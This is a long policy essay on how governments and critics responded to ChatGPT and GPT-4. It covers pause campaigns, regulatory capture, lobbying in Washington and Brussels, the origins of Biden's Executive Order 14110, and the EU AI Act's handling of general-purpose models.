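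Andreessen also thinks delaying AI harms people. In a manifesto quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), he wrote that AI can save lives "if we let it". This is a serious objection to any rule that delays useful medical technology, but a much weaker objection to a duty to report test results.

In 2025, Thierer was still calling for restraint, and his *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium* (Thierer, 2025) proposed a temporary halt to AI regulation he considered premature. Leicht also had doubts about early rules but disagreed with that approach. He was glad when the Senate voted 99–1 that summer to drop a moratorium on state AI laws, because he thought governments might need to act quickly at any time.

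When Biden signed his order, Thierer warned that voluntary guidelines could become a "back-door regulatory regime" (R Street Institute, *Biden touts safety in AI order that gives feds more control*), and that warning looks more plausible in 2026 than it did at first. Other free-market writers raised the same fear about Trump's order of June 2026. CEI's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach* welcomed the absence of licensing but saw signs of a growing government role in choosing "trusted partners". RealClearMarkets' *A Safety-Obsessed White House Threatens AI's American Future* (2026) argued that "voluntary" often means "comply, or else", and accused the administration of having already retaliated against Anthropic. If companies expect punishment for refusing, a voluntary scheme can burden them more than its text suggests.

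### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that drastic measures to control superintelligent AI would make matters much worse if AI develops like earlier technologies. They expect its economic effects to arrive slowly, because businesses need time to build products and reorganise their work. They acknowledge that criminals don't need that time, so slow economic change doesn't mean misuse is far off.

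Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to misuse is resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. When malicious programs spread across the early internet, teenagers could bring down major websites. Defenders responded by paying people to report flaws, improving browsers and repairing software faster, without restricting access to computers. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest better screening of synthetic biology orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they warn against "the false comfort of prediction". Their proposed precautions would be useful even if predictions about AI are wrong, because they would also stop some attackers who never used AI.

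Governments could have begun most of that work in 2023, or long before, so this is not an argument for waiting. Leicht wanted them to learn more before they wrote binding rules, and Thierer wanted them to leave developers alone unless their products did harm. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to spend early, but on defences throughout society.

Narayanan and Kapoor kept this position in 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. The essay responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable abilities justify extraordinary regulation. They argue that controls on nuclear weapons were at least partly enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium, but that AI has no equivalent bottleneck and openly available models are only months behind the best ones. A restriction would therefore delay access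 by a few months, and governments would need ever harsher controls to keep it effective.

They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it restricts people before harm has occurred, burdens companies for what criminals might do with their products, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Biden's order bypassed Congress but restricted very little, so by this test it was fairly mild. They also consider voluntary testing before release mild, and think it could give defenders time to prepare.

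Extra time helps less against some dangers than others. Leicht told ChinaTalk that early access to a model like Mythos lets defenders repair software before attackers can exploit it, but nobody could stockpile vaccines against every pathogen that an equivalent model for biology might design. Screening orders and tracking materials would still make an attack harder, but would help little once a new disease was spreading.

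Resilience also requires many agencies, companies and local bodies to work together, which Narayanan and Kapoor admit the American government does badly. They warn that if it fails to invest, it may have to resort to more burdensome and less effective measures. Leicht thinks something similar happened over Mythos, when the administration overreacted because it had built too little expertise to have a light response available.

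## The case that the response was too weak or was shaped by the companies

Other critics thought governments had done far too little in 2023. After the Bletchley summit, some participants published an open letter complaining that the summit had produced no formal rules and that AI companies had too much say in regulating their own industry. According to Fortune (2024), they wanted "enforceable regulatory mandates" instead of voluntary measures.

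Two groups share that complaint but want different remedies. Campaigners for a pause in AI development think governments used the public's alarm to obtain pledges when they could have used it to limit how powerful AI became. Critics of the technology industry think the alarm was part of the problem, because it drew politicians' attention to a distant catastrophe and away from harm that AI was already doing, and helped the companies gain a role in writing the rules.

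### What the pause campaigners wanted

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. FLI's president, the MIT professor Max Tegmark, never expected an immediate pause. In an interview with Albergotti (2023), *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, he said he had mainly wanted people to feel safe asking whether AI should slow down.

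In its detailed demands, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked for lasting regulation. *FLI on “A Statement on AI Risk” and Next Steps* (2023) proposed rules modeled on the American approval process for new drugs. Before releasing a sufficiently capable system, a developer would have to show that the expected benefits outweighed the risks. Auditors would examine the developer's precautions before a large training run began. FLI also wanted international agreements, an agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites, and a ban on openly publishing the most powerful models unless they met strict requirements.

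The main difference from Biden's order is the burden of proof. FLI would have made a company wait until it had satisfied a regulator.

PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, wanted all UN members to sign a treaty that would ban training any general AI system more powerful than GPT-4 unless its safety could be guaranteed. The group accepted that such a guarantee might never be possible, in which case the ban would be permanent.

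The first year fell short of these demands. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the pause letter, saw "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action" (Future of Life Institute, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation*, 2023). In *The Pause Letter* (2024), the institute's executive director, Aguirre, applauded Biden's order, the Bletchley Declaration and the AI Act, but thought the most powerful systems were still "largely ungoverned".

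### Whether governments could have imposed such limits

FLI argued that rivals had agreed to limit dangerous technologies before. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975. These precedents are real but less encouraging than FLI made them sound. The nuclear treaty came 25 years after Hiroshima, much longer than a policy window stays open. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining the convention, which had no inspectors to detect it.

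Enforcement might be easier for AI, at least for a while. PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* points out that a single company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and that very few companies design or manufacture the chips. Tegmark added that the largest data centres are visible from space. But PauseAI also expected training to become so cheap that governments would have to consider restricting the publication of new algorithms and even improvements in ordinary computers. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that controls on AI have to become harsher to keep working applies fully here.

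Tegmark thought lobbyists exaggerated the problem of China. He argued that the Chinese Communist Party wants to stay in control, so it has its own reasons to stop a Chinese company from building something the party cannot control. Aguirre told Axios (*The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, 2023) that China's approval process for chatbots proved that governments could slow releases. But that process covered products, and a government can be strict about what chatbots tell the public while encouraging companies to train stronger ones. PauseAI went further and suggested that a ban in the United States, or even in California alone, would be enough at first because China was far behind, but DeepSeek's R1 made that very hard to believe.

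The campaigners also argued that voters agreed with them. Tegmark cited a poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause. But people can tell a pollster they favour a pause without giving anything up, and a senator also needs to know whether they would still want one if it had drawbacks. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings and wanted regulation, told witnesses that he didn't think a pause would happen, and compared the AI industry to a gold rush. If even a supporter of regulation didn't expect a pause, there probably weren't enough votes for one.

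A licensing law looks less far-fetched, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked for a licensing agency at the first of those hearings. Congress did not create one. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* observes that nearly three years passed between ChatGPT's launch and California's SB 53, a fairly light transparency law. Governments may have wasted their best chance to act, or that chance may never have been as good as it looked.

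The most persuasive version of the complaint about wasted attention is a modest one, that governments could have tried to make the companies' existing promises enforceable. This would have needed neither a treaty nor a pause. The newsletter article *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order* reports that researchers checked how well sixteen companies had kept their voluntary commitments to the White House. The average score was 52 percent, and eleven companies scored zero on protecting the files that make up a trained model. FLI's own assessment, covered in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), found that the largest companies had since weakened key safety commitments. FLI is a campaign group with a case to make, but its finding is what one would expect, because companies can break voluntary promises without serious consequences, as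 AI Safety Newsletter's *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* notes.

### The argument that catastrophe was a distraction

PauseAI says companies might accept regulation because they could capture it and use it against their competitors. The second camp believed this had already begun. The economist George Stigler argued that an industry generally acquires its own regulation and has it run for its benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that AI is especially prone to this because the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

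The AI Now Institute regards the concentration of economic and political power in the technology industry as the core problem with AI, according to *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024). Timnit Gebru came to a similar view at Google, where she co-led the ethical AI team. She co-wrote a paper on the harms of ever larger language models, from bias to energy use, and Google forced her out. When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause, she and her co-authors replied that regulators should deal with what companies were already doing.

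Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) cites cases in the Netherlands, Britain and Australia, where biased algorithms led to false accusations of benefit fraud against thousands of people. Rules for frontier models would not have helped those people, because the algorithms were much simpler than GPT-4.

Politicians have limited time for AI, so time spent on human extinction leaves less for the algorithms used in decisions about welfare benefits. Talk of extinction also makes the technology sound so powerful and mysterious that only its makers seem qualified to advise on it. Companies could therefore gain from warnings about their own products, as long as the resulting rules applied mainly to future models.

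Critics also point to the people who carried these warnings to Washington. In October 2023, Fortune (2023) covered the influence on AI regulation of fellows funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has spent heavily on preventing AI catastrophes. Paying for advisers certainly buys access, but such funders and the AI companies are not one group with one interest. FLI's campaign, the best known on catastrophic risk, asked the companies to stop training their most valuable products, which went against their commercial interests.

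### How companies could influence every stage of policy

Khanal and colleagues argue that large technology companies have become powerful enough to undermine the separation between Kingdon's three streams.

In the problem stream, companies influence what people see as a problem by hiring leading researchers, funding academic work and running platforms that affect which journalism reaches readers. DataEthics' *Big Tech Is Still Pulling the Strings in Politics* highlights another point from the same study, that generative AI could help companies spot emerging issues early and frame them before anyone else does. In the policy stream, companies own much of the digital infrastructure on which governments depend, so solutions that use their products tend to look cheaper and more practical. In the politics stream, they gain influence by financing political actors, employing lobbyists and exchanging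 staff with governments.

A company can get the policy it prefers without anyone acting corruptly. Suppose an education ministry worries about pupils cheating with chatbots. Its academic advisers may have received money from a chatbot company, the easiest remedy to buy may be that company's detection software, and the lobbyist recommending it may once have worked at the ministry.

Khanal and colleagues add a "technology stream" to Kingdon's three streams, because companies also determine which technologies become available. They treat ChatGPT's launch as a focusing event that sped up the concentration of power. In a 2026 follow-up, they call these companies "super policy entrepreneurs" because they work in every stream at once, which ordinary policy entrepreneurs rarely do.

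This account explains well how companies could shape policy, but it does not show that they shaped any particular measure. It also fits Google or Microsoft better than OpenAI, which had no search engine or social network in 2022 and relied on Microsoft's computers. Because the influence it describes is so broad, it can explain almost any result after the fact. Taeihagh acknowledges a limit to this influence, telling NUS, his university, that governments are far from passive and that public backlash can still stop the companies from getting their way.

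### Who testified to the Senate

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) looked for industry influence in 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses at the six "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024. She sorted the statements into themes and identified three assumptions that industry witnesses often made and senators took up.

One assumption was that AI would bring enormous benefits. Altman told senators that OpenAI's systems could not yet help to cure cancer or tackle climate change. At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat. Another assumption was that nobody could stop AI. A senior Nvidia executive and Senator Cory Booker both remarked that the genie was out of the bottle. Leach thinks this belief led Blumenthal to dismiss a pause. Tegmark similarly compared talk of inevitability to psychological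 warfare. The last assumption was that American companies were building AI that served American values, so heavy regulation would be un-American or would help China.

Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but in her own table she classes only eight of the 21 simply as current industry representatives, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Adding former employees and academics with industry ties brings the total to 13, but that group includes Marcus, Yoshua Bengio and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper on language models with Gebru. These three hardly speak for the companies. It is more significant that no witness represented a trade union or people harmed by an automated system.

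Leach also does not count how often each kind of witness expressed each assumption, or compare the hearings with what senators believed beforehand. American senators would have admired American innovation without hearing from Nvidia. The hearings are especially weak evidence for the distraction argument, because none of the three assumptions concerns extinction, and two of the six hearings dealt with journalism and election deepfakes, which were already problems at the time.

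### Lobbying in Washington

Lobbying figures for 2023 cast doubt on PauseAI's view that its campaign had the advantage of facing few companies able to lobby. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, counted 460 organisations that lobbied on AI that year, up from roughly 160 in 2022, as reported in ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. Corporations and their trade groups hired 85 percent of the lobbyists, according to Public Citizen's *AI Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* (2024). The number lobbying the White House on AI grew from 323 in the first quarter to 931 in the fourth.

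The timing leaves little doubt that ChatGPT's success brought lobbyists in, but it is weaker evidence of what they achieved. Many probably came because the White House was already preparing an executive order, so the policy may have caused the lobbying as much as the reverse. The counts also cover many organizations besides AI developers, and the second-largest employer of AI lobbyists was Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software.

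Lawmakers and lobbyists told ABC News that the campaign had worked, citing the lack of progress on any bill to regulate AI. That fits the first camp's complaint better than the second's, because an industry that wanted rules written in its favour would have needed Congress to pass some.

### OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels

The best-documented case of a company getting what it wanted comes from Europe. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on records of OpenAI's dealings with the European Commission, obtained through freedom of information requests. In September 2022, the company sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as "high risk", a label that carried strict duties. It objected to an amendment that would have applied the label to systems producing text or images that people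 might mistake for human work. It also asked for exceptions in education and employment, such as for a system that only drafts exam questions for a teacher to check.

The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and included an exemption much like the one OpenAI had sought. It placed a smaller set of duties on developers of powerful models, an approach OpenAI supported. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views. By then Altman had told reporters that the company might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply, and had withdrawn the threat.

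This shows that OpenAI asked for lighter rules in private while calling for regulation in public. It doesn't show how much the request mattered, because Microsoft and Google had lobbied for much the same thing. OpenAI sent its paper two months before ChatGPT launched, so the paper isn't evidence that it exploited the alarm over ChatGPT. In the paper, OpenAI argued that its products were already safe enough, which is nearly the opposite of distracting officials with warnings about the end of the world. The duties on models were lighter than OpenAI had feared, but the Commission's original proposal had included none.

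### Companies that fought the rules

Several of the largest companies opposed the rules of 2023, which they should have defended if they had designed them to keep out competitors, as Andreessen also feared. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, although the bill demanded less than the licensing system Altman had recommended to the Senate. Bloomberg Government notes that the proposed moratorium on state AI laws failed in 2025 after Republican senators objected. That failure is hard to reconcile with the view that the industry controls Congress.

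The companies also disagree with each other. By September 2026, OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety requirements, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly called Trump about a proposed AI regulator. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, found that industry would run the regulator under either design then being considered.

The evidence counts against the idea that companies used fear of catastrophe to obtain rules that protected them. It fits much better with the idea that they kept the rules weak. A company can welcome regulation in general, which commits it to nothing, and oppose each bill that would bind it. The pattern continued in October 2026, when Trump announced a "morally binding" accord with AI developers. Wheeler (2026) objected in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the accord let the companies define the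 scope of their own oversight.

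## How far ChatGPT and GPT-4 caused the American measures of 2023

Federal officials were working on AI policy before ChatGPT launched, though critics and defenders of the American measures of 2023 mostly assume that ChatGPT prompted them. The timing is consistent with that assumption, since President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 exactly eleven months after the launch. But some of the best-known events of those eleven months had little visible effect on the order.

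### What was already under way

In October 2022, the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a nonbinding set of principles for automated systems that affect people's lives, such as programs that screen job applicants. In January 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, released a voluntary guide called the AI Risk Management Framework. ChatGPT had come out two months earlier, but the framework was not a response to it, because NIST had been working on the guide since mid-2021.

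Congress had also passed a law in December 2020 that required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, to issue guidance within 270 days on how agencies should use AI. The OMB missed that deadline by years.

According to the Washington Examiner's *Barack Obama has been working for months*, Obama had also talked to Biden about the large advances in AI he noticed during 2022, and Biden urged him to work with the administration on policy.

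### From the pause letter to the extinction statement

The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter two weeks after GPT-4's release. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at the start, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of the AI companies Stability AI and Conjecture. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), its staff wrote the letter after consulting experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. People shared the letter on social media before the institute was ready, and some maliciously added the names of others who had not signed. The institute's list of *FLI Open Letters* now gives 31,810 signatories.

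The six-month pause would not have affected other research or existing products. No leading developer stopped training. In the same week, a campaign group asked the Federal Trade Commission to block new GPT releases, and UNESCO called on governments to adopt its ethical framework for AI. The institute cited both as signs of momentum, but the framework dated from 2021, so at most UNESCO used the letter as an occasion to promote it.

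A less famous demand in the letter, for oversight and tracking of highly capable AI systems and large pools of computing power, came closer to becoming policy. Biden's order later required companies to report on both. This doesn't prove that officials got the idea from the letter, because policy specialists had also been discussing it.

On 4 May, Vice President Harris and nine senior officials, including the national security adviser, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. Biden dropped in and told them that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger", according to the Associated Press' *Biden, Harris meet with CEOs about AI risks* (2023). OpenAI and Anthropic, then fairly small companies, probably would not have got that meeting a year earlier. But the officials' requests were less new. They asked the companies to follow the Blueprint and NIST's framework,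 both of which already existed, according to the White House (2023).

The administration also announced $140 million for seven new AI research institutes, as Smithsonian Magazine's *White House Urges A.I. Leaders to Consider the Technology's Risks* reports. Eighteen such institutes already existed, so the administration was expanding an old programme at an opportune time.

ChatGPT had much more influence on the Senate hearing on 16 May. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened it by playing a recording that imitated his voice. According to Crowell & Moring's *Overview of the first U.S. Senate hearing on the "Oversight of A.I."* (2023), software had cloned the voice from his speeches and ChatGPT had drafted the words. The recording included a warning about "what happens when technology outpaces regulation" (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023).

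Sam Altman then proposed a licensing agency, either American or global. Cheddar's *ChatGPT's chief testifies before Congress* quotes him saying that it should be able to "take that license away" from a company that broke safety standards. Gary Marcus also wanted a regulator for AI. SecurityWeek reported that IBM's Christina Montgomery disagreed and asked for rules on particular uses of AI instead of on the technology itself. The law firm Pillsbury named four senators who supported the idea of an agency at the hearing: the Democrats Dick Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and the Republican Lindsey Graham.

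The hearing produced remarkable agreement but no law, and Biden's order did not require licences either. The hearing shows how much attention ChatGPT had attracted in the Senate, but it is poor evidence that the attention led to policy.

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Altman, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories. Company leaders could sign this statement more easily than the pause letter because it contained no specific demands.

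The statement came too late to have started the White House's work. It may have made officials take extreme risks more seriously, but the order shows little sign of its influence. The order's opening lists fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and threats to national security, but not extinction. The closest the order comes to that risk is a later clause about models that could escape human control through deception.

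### The companies' voluntary commitments

On 21 July, seven companies came to the White House to announce eight promises: the four from the May meeting, plus Amazon, Meta and a start-up called Inflection. The White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) gives the full text. The companies promised to:

- test models internally and with outside experts, including for help with biological weapons, hacking and the ability to copy themselves;
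- share information about risks with governments and each other;
- protect the weights of unreleased models, meaning the files that make up a trained model;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- help users recognise AI-generated images and audio, for example with watermarks;
- publish reports on what their models can do and where they fail;
- prioritise research on social risks such as bias;
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

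Promises about particular models applied only to future ones more powerful than GPT-4 and its competitors, so the models that had caused the alarm were exempt. The companies intended the promises to last until regulation on the same subjects took effect.

ChatGPT had made AI a public issue, but GPT-4 did more to determine which models the new measures would cover. The pause letter and the commitments both used GPT-4 to define which models they covered, and the compute threshold in Biden's order was slightly above GPT-4's estimated training compute.

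The White House fact sheet on the commitments (2023) also helps to date the executive order. In it, the administration announced that it was already developing an order and would pursue legislation with both parties. It had consulted twenty other governments about the commitments, which suggests it had been working on them for some time.

### What the executive order did

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the government. It can bind private companies only where an existing law gives the president that power. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) relied on the Defense Production Act for its strictest provisions.

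The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing or intending to develop a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a general model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that could seriously endanger security or public health. Its examples were models that help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automate powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control. Until the department set a technical definition, the requirement applied mainly to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

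A company in this position had to tell the government about its training plans, who held the model's weights and how it protected them from theft. It also had to share the results of any red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something harmful, but the reporting provisions didn't require it to run such tests. Hagy and Jones (2023) noted in *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden's new order* that the government could sue companies that failed to report.

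Most of the order was addressed to federal agencies. Its main provisions on safety, and on the government's own use of AI, compare with earlier policy as follows:

| Subject | Whom the order bound | What existed before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on the most powerful models | Their developers | No comparable federal duty |
| Reports on very large computing clusters | Anyone who owned or acquired one | No comparable federal duty |
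| Reports on foreigners who train large models on American cloud services | The Commerce Department, which had to propose rules for cloud companies | A January 2021 order on identifying foreign cloud customers |
| Guidance on testing and managing risks | NIST, which had to write it; companies could ignore it | Drafts of the AI Risk Management Framework |
| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Agencies, which had to make it a condition of research funding | Voluntary federal guidance from 2010 |
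| The government's own use of AI | Federal agencies | The 2020 law and the Blueprint |

The cloud provisions had a separate legal basis. Biden told Congress in *House Document 118-75* that they addressed a continuing national emergency over cyberattacks, which Obama had declared in 2015.

The number of tasks in the executive order depends on how one counts them. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 tasks for over 50 federal bodies, while Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) counted 150. By Stanford's count, 72 percent had a deadline, nearly always within a year. The most common subject was hiring people who understood AI, with 21 tasks, which fits the defenders' view that the government's main problem was ignorance.

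### What moved Biden

The most direct evidence that surprise mattered comes from Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser. She and Biden tried ChatGPT in spring 2023, according to *Biden used ChatGPT for the first time* (Varanasi, 2024). They asked it to explain a lawsuit between Delaware and New Jersey to a first grader, and to write a legal brief and a song in the style of Bruce Springsteen. Prabhakar remembered Biden saying "Wow, I can't believe it could do that." He later asked his staff to deal with the risks, which led to the order.

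Image and voice generators did more than ChatGPT or GPT-4 to prompt the part of Biden's order on labels and watermarks. Boak and O'Brien (2023) report in *Biden signing new AI order* that the danger of faked images and sounds led him to prioritise these measures. He and Prabhakar also generated a picture of his dog in the Oval Office, which ChatGPT could not do at the time, so they must have used another program. The cloned voices that he found disturbing came from other software too.

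Biden gave the subject a lot of time. According to Boak and O'Brien, his Cabinet and his council of science advisers each discussed it at two meetings. His final review of the order was supposed to last 30 minutes and took 70, in a week when he was also dealing with a mass shooting in Maine and the war between Israel and Hamas. His chief of staff, Jeff Zients, recalled him saying, "We can't move at a normal government pace."

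Alondra Nelson, who had overseen the Blueprint, gave a similar account in *Biden's legacy on AI policy* (Shivaram, 2024), saying that the administration was under pressure after ChatGPT and moved much faster than the government had with large technology companies before. Zients and Nelson both had reasons to make the administration look energetic, and Nelson left the White House early in 2023. Still, the dates support their accounts. NIST took about eighteen months to write a voluntary framework, while the White House produced the commitments and a much longer order within about seven months of Biden's session with ChatGPT.

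The evidence that *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* influenced the executive order is much weaker. Bruce Reed had watched the film, whose villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine, with Biden at Camp David. Hagy and Jones wrote that it had helped inspire the order, but Reed said only that if Biden hadn't been worried before, "he saw plenty more to worry about". The film almost certainly didn't start the work on the order. It premiered on 12 July, and the White House announced nine days later that it was developing an order. Biden had already discussed AI with Obama over lunch in June, according to Good Morning America's *Obama helped President Biden draft AI executive order* (2023).

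The order itself contains the best evidence against surprise as the main cause. It states that it builds on the Blueprint and NIST's framework, and it directs NIST to write a companion to that framework covering generative AI. Its sections on civil rights continue work that Biden had begun well before ChatGPT. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre that criticised the order, thought concerns about discrimination and lost jobs had driven it. The Blueprint had already raised concerns about discrimination in 2022.

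The deadlines are ambiguous evidence of ChatGPT's influence. Stanford HAI suggested that they were short either because agencies had already started on many of the tasks or because the administration wanted to finish before a possible change of president. Either could be true even if ChatGPT had caused no alarm. However, 90 percent of the safety tasks had a deadline, compared with 64 percent of the civil rights tasks and half of those on workers and privacy. If the administration had only been finishing its old programme, the civil rights tasks would probably have been at least as urgent. Officials seem to have kept their old agenda but given priority to a newer one.

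### Opinion among local officials, and bills in Congress

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) gives a rare measurement of politicians' views before and after ChatGPT's release. It surveyed 524 elected officials of American counties, cities and towns in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent overall, from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans, and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats.

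The officials also became more pessimistic. In 2022, 37 percent expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be good and 35 percent expected it to be bad. A year later, 22 percent expected it to be good and 55 percent bad.

The surveys can't show how much of these large one-year changes ChatGPT caused, though it is the obvious explanation. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that other influences may have contributed. The second survey took place in May and June 2023, after the pause letter and around the time of the extinction statement, so its results reflect both the campaign about AI and the technology itself. A majority had also favoured regulation before ChatGPT. The surprise seems to have persuaded many Republicans of a view that most Democrats already held.

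Local officials don't write federal law, and across the two surveys 52 percent of them felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. But majorities of the officials in both parties favoured regulating it, which suggests that Congress had an unusual opportunity to act.

Members of Congress introduced 181 bills on AI in 2023, up from 88 in 2022. Part of that rise may be routine, because 2023 was the first year of a new Congress, when members tend to introduce more bills. None became a comprehensive AI law. Hatz and colleagues found that some bills had got through committee, mostly those about the government's own use of AI. State legislators did only slightly better, introducing 191 bills in 2023 and enacting 14.

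Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, tried to turn the interest into legislation. He announced a framework for AI law in June 2023 and held nine closed meetings, called AI Insight Forums, between September and December. Company heads, researchers, trade unionists and campaigners attended. The forums led to a policy roadmap in May 2024 but no comprehensive law.

CSIS's *The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* argues that Biden relied on his executive powers because Congress could not agree. That is plausible for technology policy in general, since Congress had failed for years to regulate social media. But the failure of Schumer's forums can't have prompted the order, because the White House was developing the order before the first forum met. Biden's staff apparently didn't expect Congress to act in time.

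### Which measures would have come anyway

The voluntary commitments are the measure that most clearly resulted from surprise. They defined the models they covered by comparison with GPT-4, and there is no sign that a similar agreement was being prepared before ChatGPT. Surprise probably also led to the duty to report on powerful models. The Blueprint and NIST's framework were both voluntary, and neither required companies to tell the government what they were training. This judgement would have to change if a draft of such a duty from before December 2022 were found. Without the surprise, specialists might still have persuaded the government to adopt a reporting duty eventually, but probably not in 2023.

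Surprise at ChatGPT and GPT-4 hastened much of the rest of Biden's order. For example, the 2020 law had required the OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI by the autumn of 2021, but the OMB didn't issue it until March 2024, five months after the order set a new deadline. Even without the surprise, NIST would presumably have extended its framework to generative AI, and the government would have tried to hire more specialists. How much later is a guess, but the OMB's record suggests it could have been years.

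ChatGPT made little or no difference to the Blueprint, the original NIST framework or the programme of research institutes. The same is probably true of two orders Biden issued in 2023. The February order on racial equity, which told agencies to prevent algorithmic discrimination, continued a policy from his earliest days in office. The August order, which restricted American investment in Chinese AI with military uses, grew out of a rivalry with China that began years before ChatGPT.

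## How far ChatGPT caused the measures in Europe, Britain and China

The European Union, Britain and China had very different plans for AI before ChatGPT. The EU was partway through negotiating a long law, Britain wanted to manage without one, and China had just issued binding rules on AI-generated text and images. All three then saw the same apparent leap in AI at the same time. Comparing their responses helps separate ChatGPT's effect from what each government already intended, though not completely, because every government had heard about ChatGPT and none can show what would have happened without it.

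### General-purpose models in the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated AI by its use, banning a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and putting strict duties on a list of "high-risk" ones, such as biometric identification. Fortune's *Regulators are coming for OpenAI but slowly* (2023) pointed out that the proposal did not deal with general-purpose systems. These systems fit the scheme badly because the same model can write a birthday poem or rank job applicants.

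The member states, negotiating in the Council of the EU, noticed the gap a year before ChatGPT was released. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then held the Council's six-month rotating presidency, proposed leaving general-purpose systems out of the law unless somebody combined them with a high-risk application (Open Future, *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope*, 2021). France took over in January 2022 and reversed this. Its May draft gave some of the high-risk duties to developers of general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes (Open Future, *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope*, 2022).

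Under the position that the Council finally adopted, the Commission would first study the likely effects and later specify how the high-risk rules should apply, as Technology's Legal Edge's *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022) explains. Ministers adopted this position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's launch, which is too soon for it to have been a response.

Some accounts from early 2023 therefore give ChatGPT too much credit. Volpicelli's *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI* (2023) said the chatbot was sending rulemakers "back to the drawing board". Cyprus Mail's *As AI booms, EU lawmakers wrangle over new rules* (2023) said lawmakers had introduced the general-purpose category to address tools like ChatGPT. MLex's *EU will struggle to keep AI rules up to date* correctly objected that member states had been debating general-purpose systems before ChatGPT came out.

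One idea that looked like a panicked reaction to ChatGPT predated its release. According to Internet Policy Review's *ChatGPT and the AI Act*, members of the European Parliament made a "last-minute addition" early in 2023 that would have classed AI-generated text as high-risk if people could mistake it for human writing. OpenAI had already objected to a very similar amendment in the paper it sent the Commission in September 2022.

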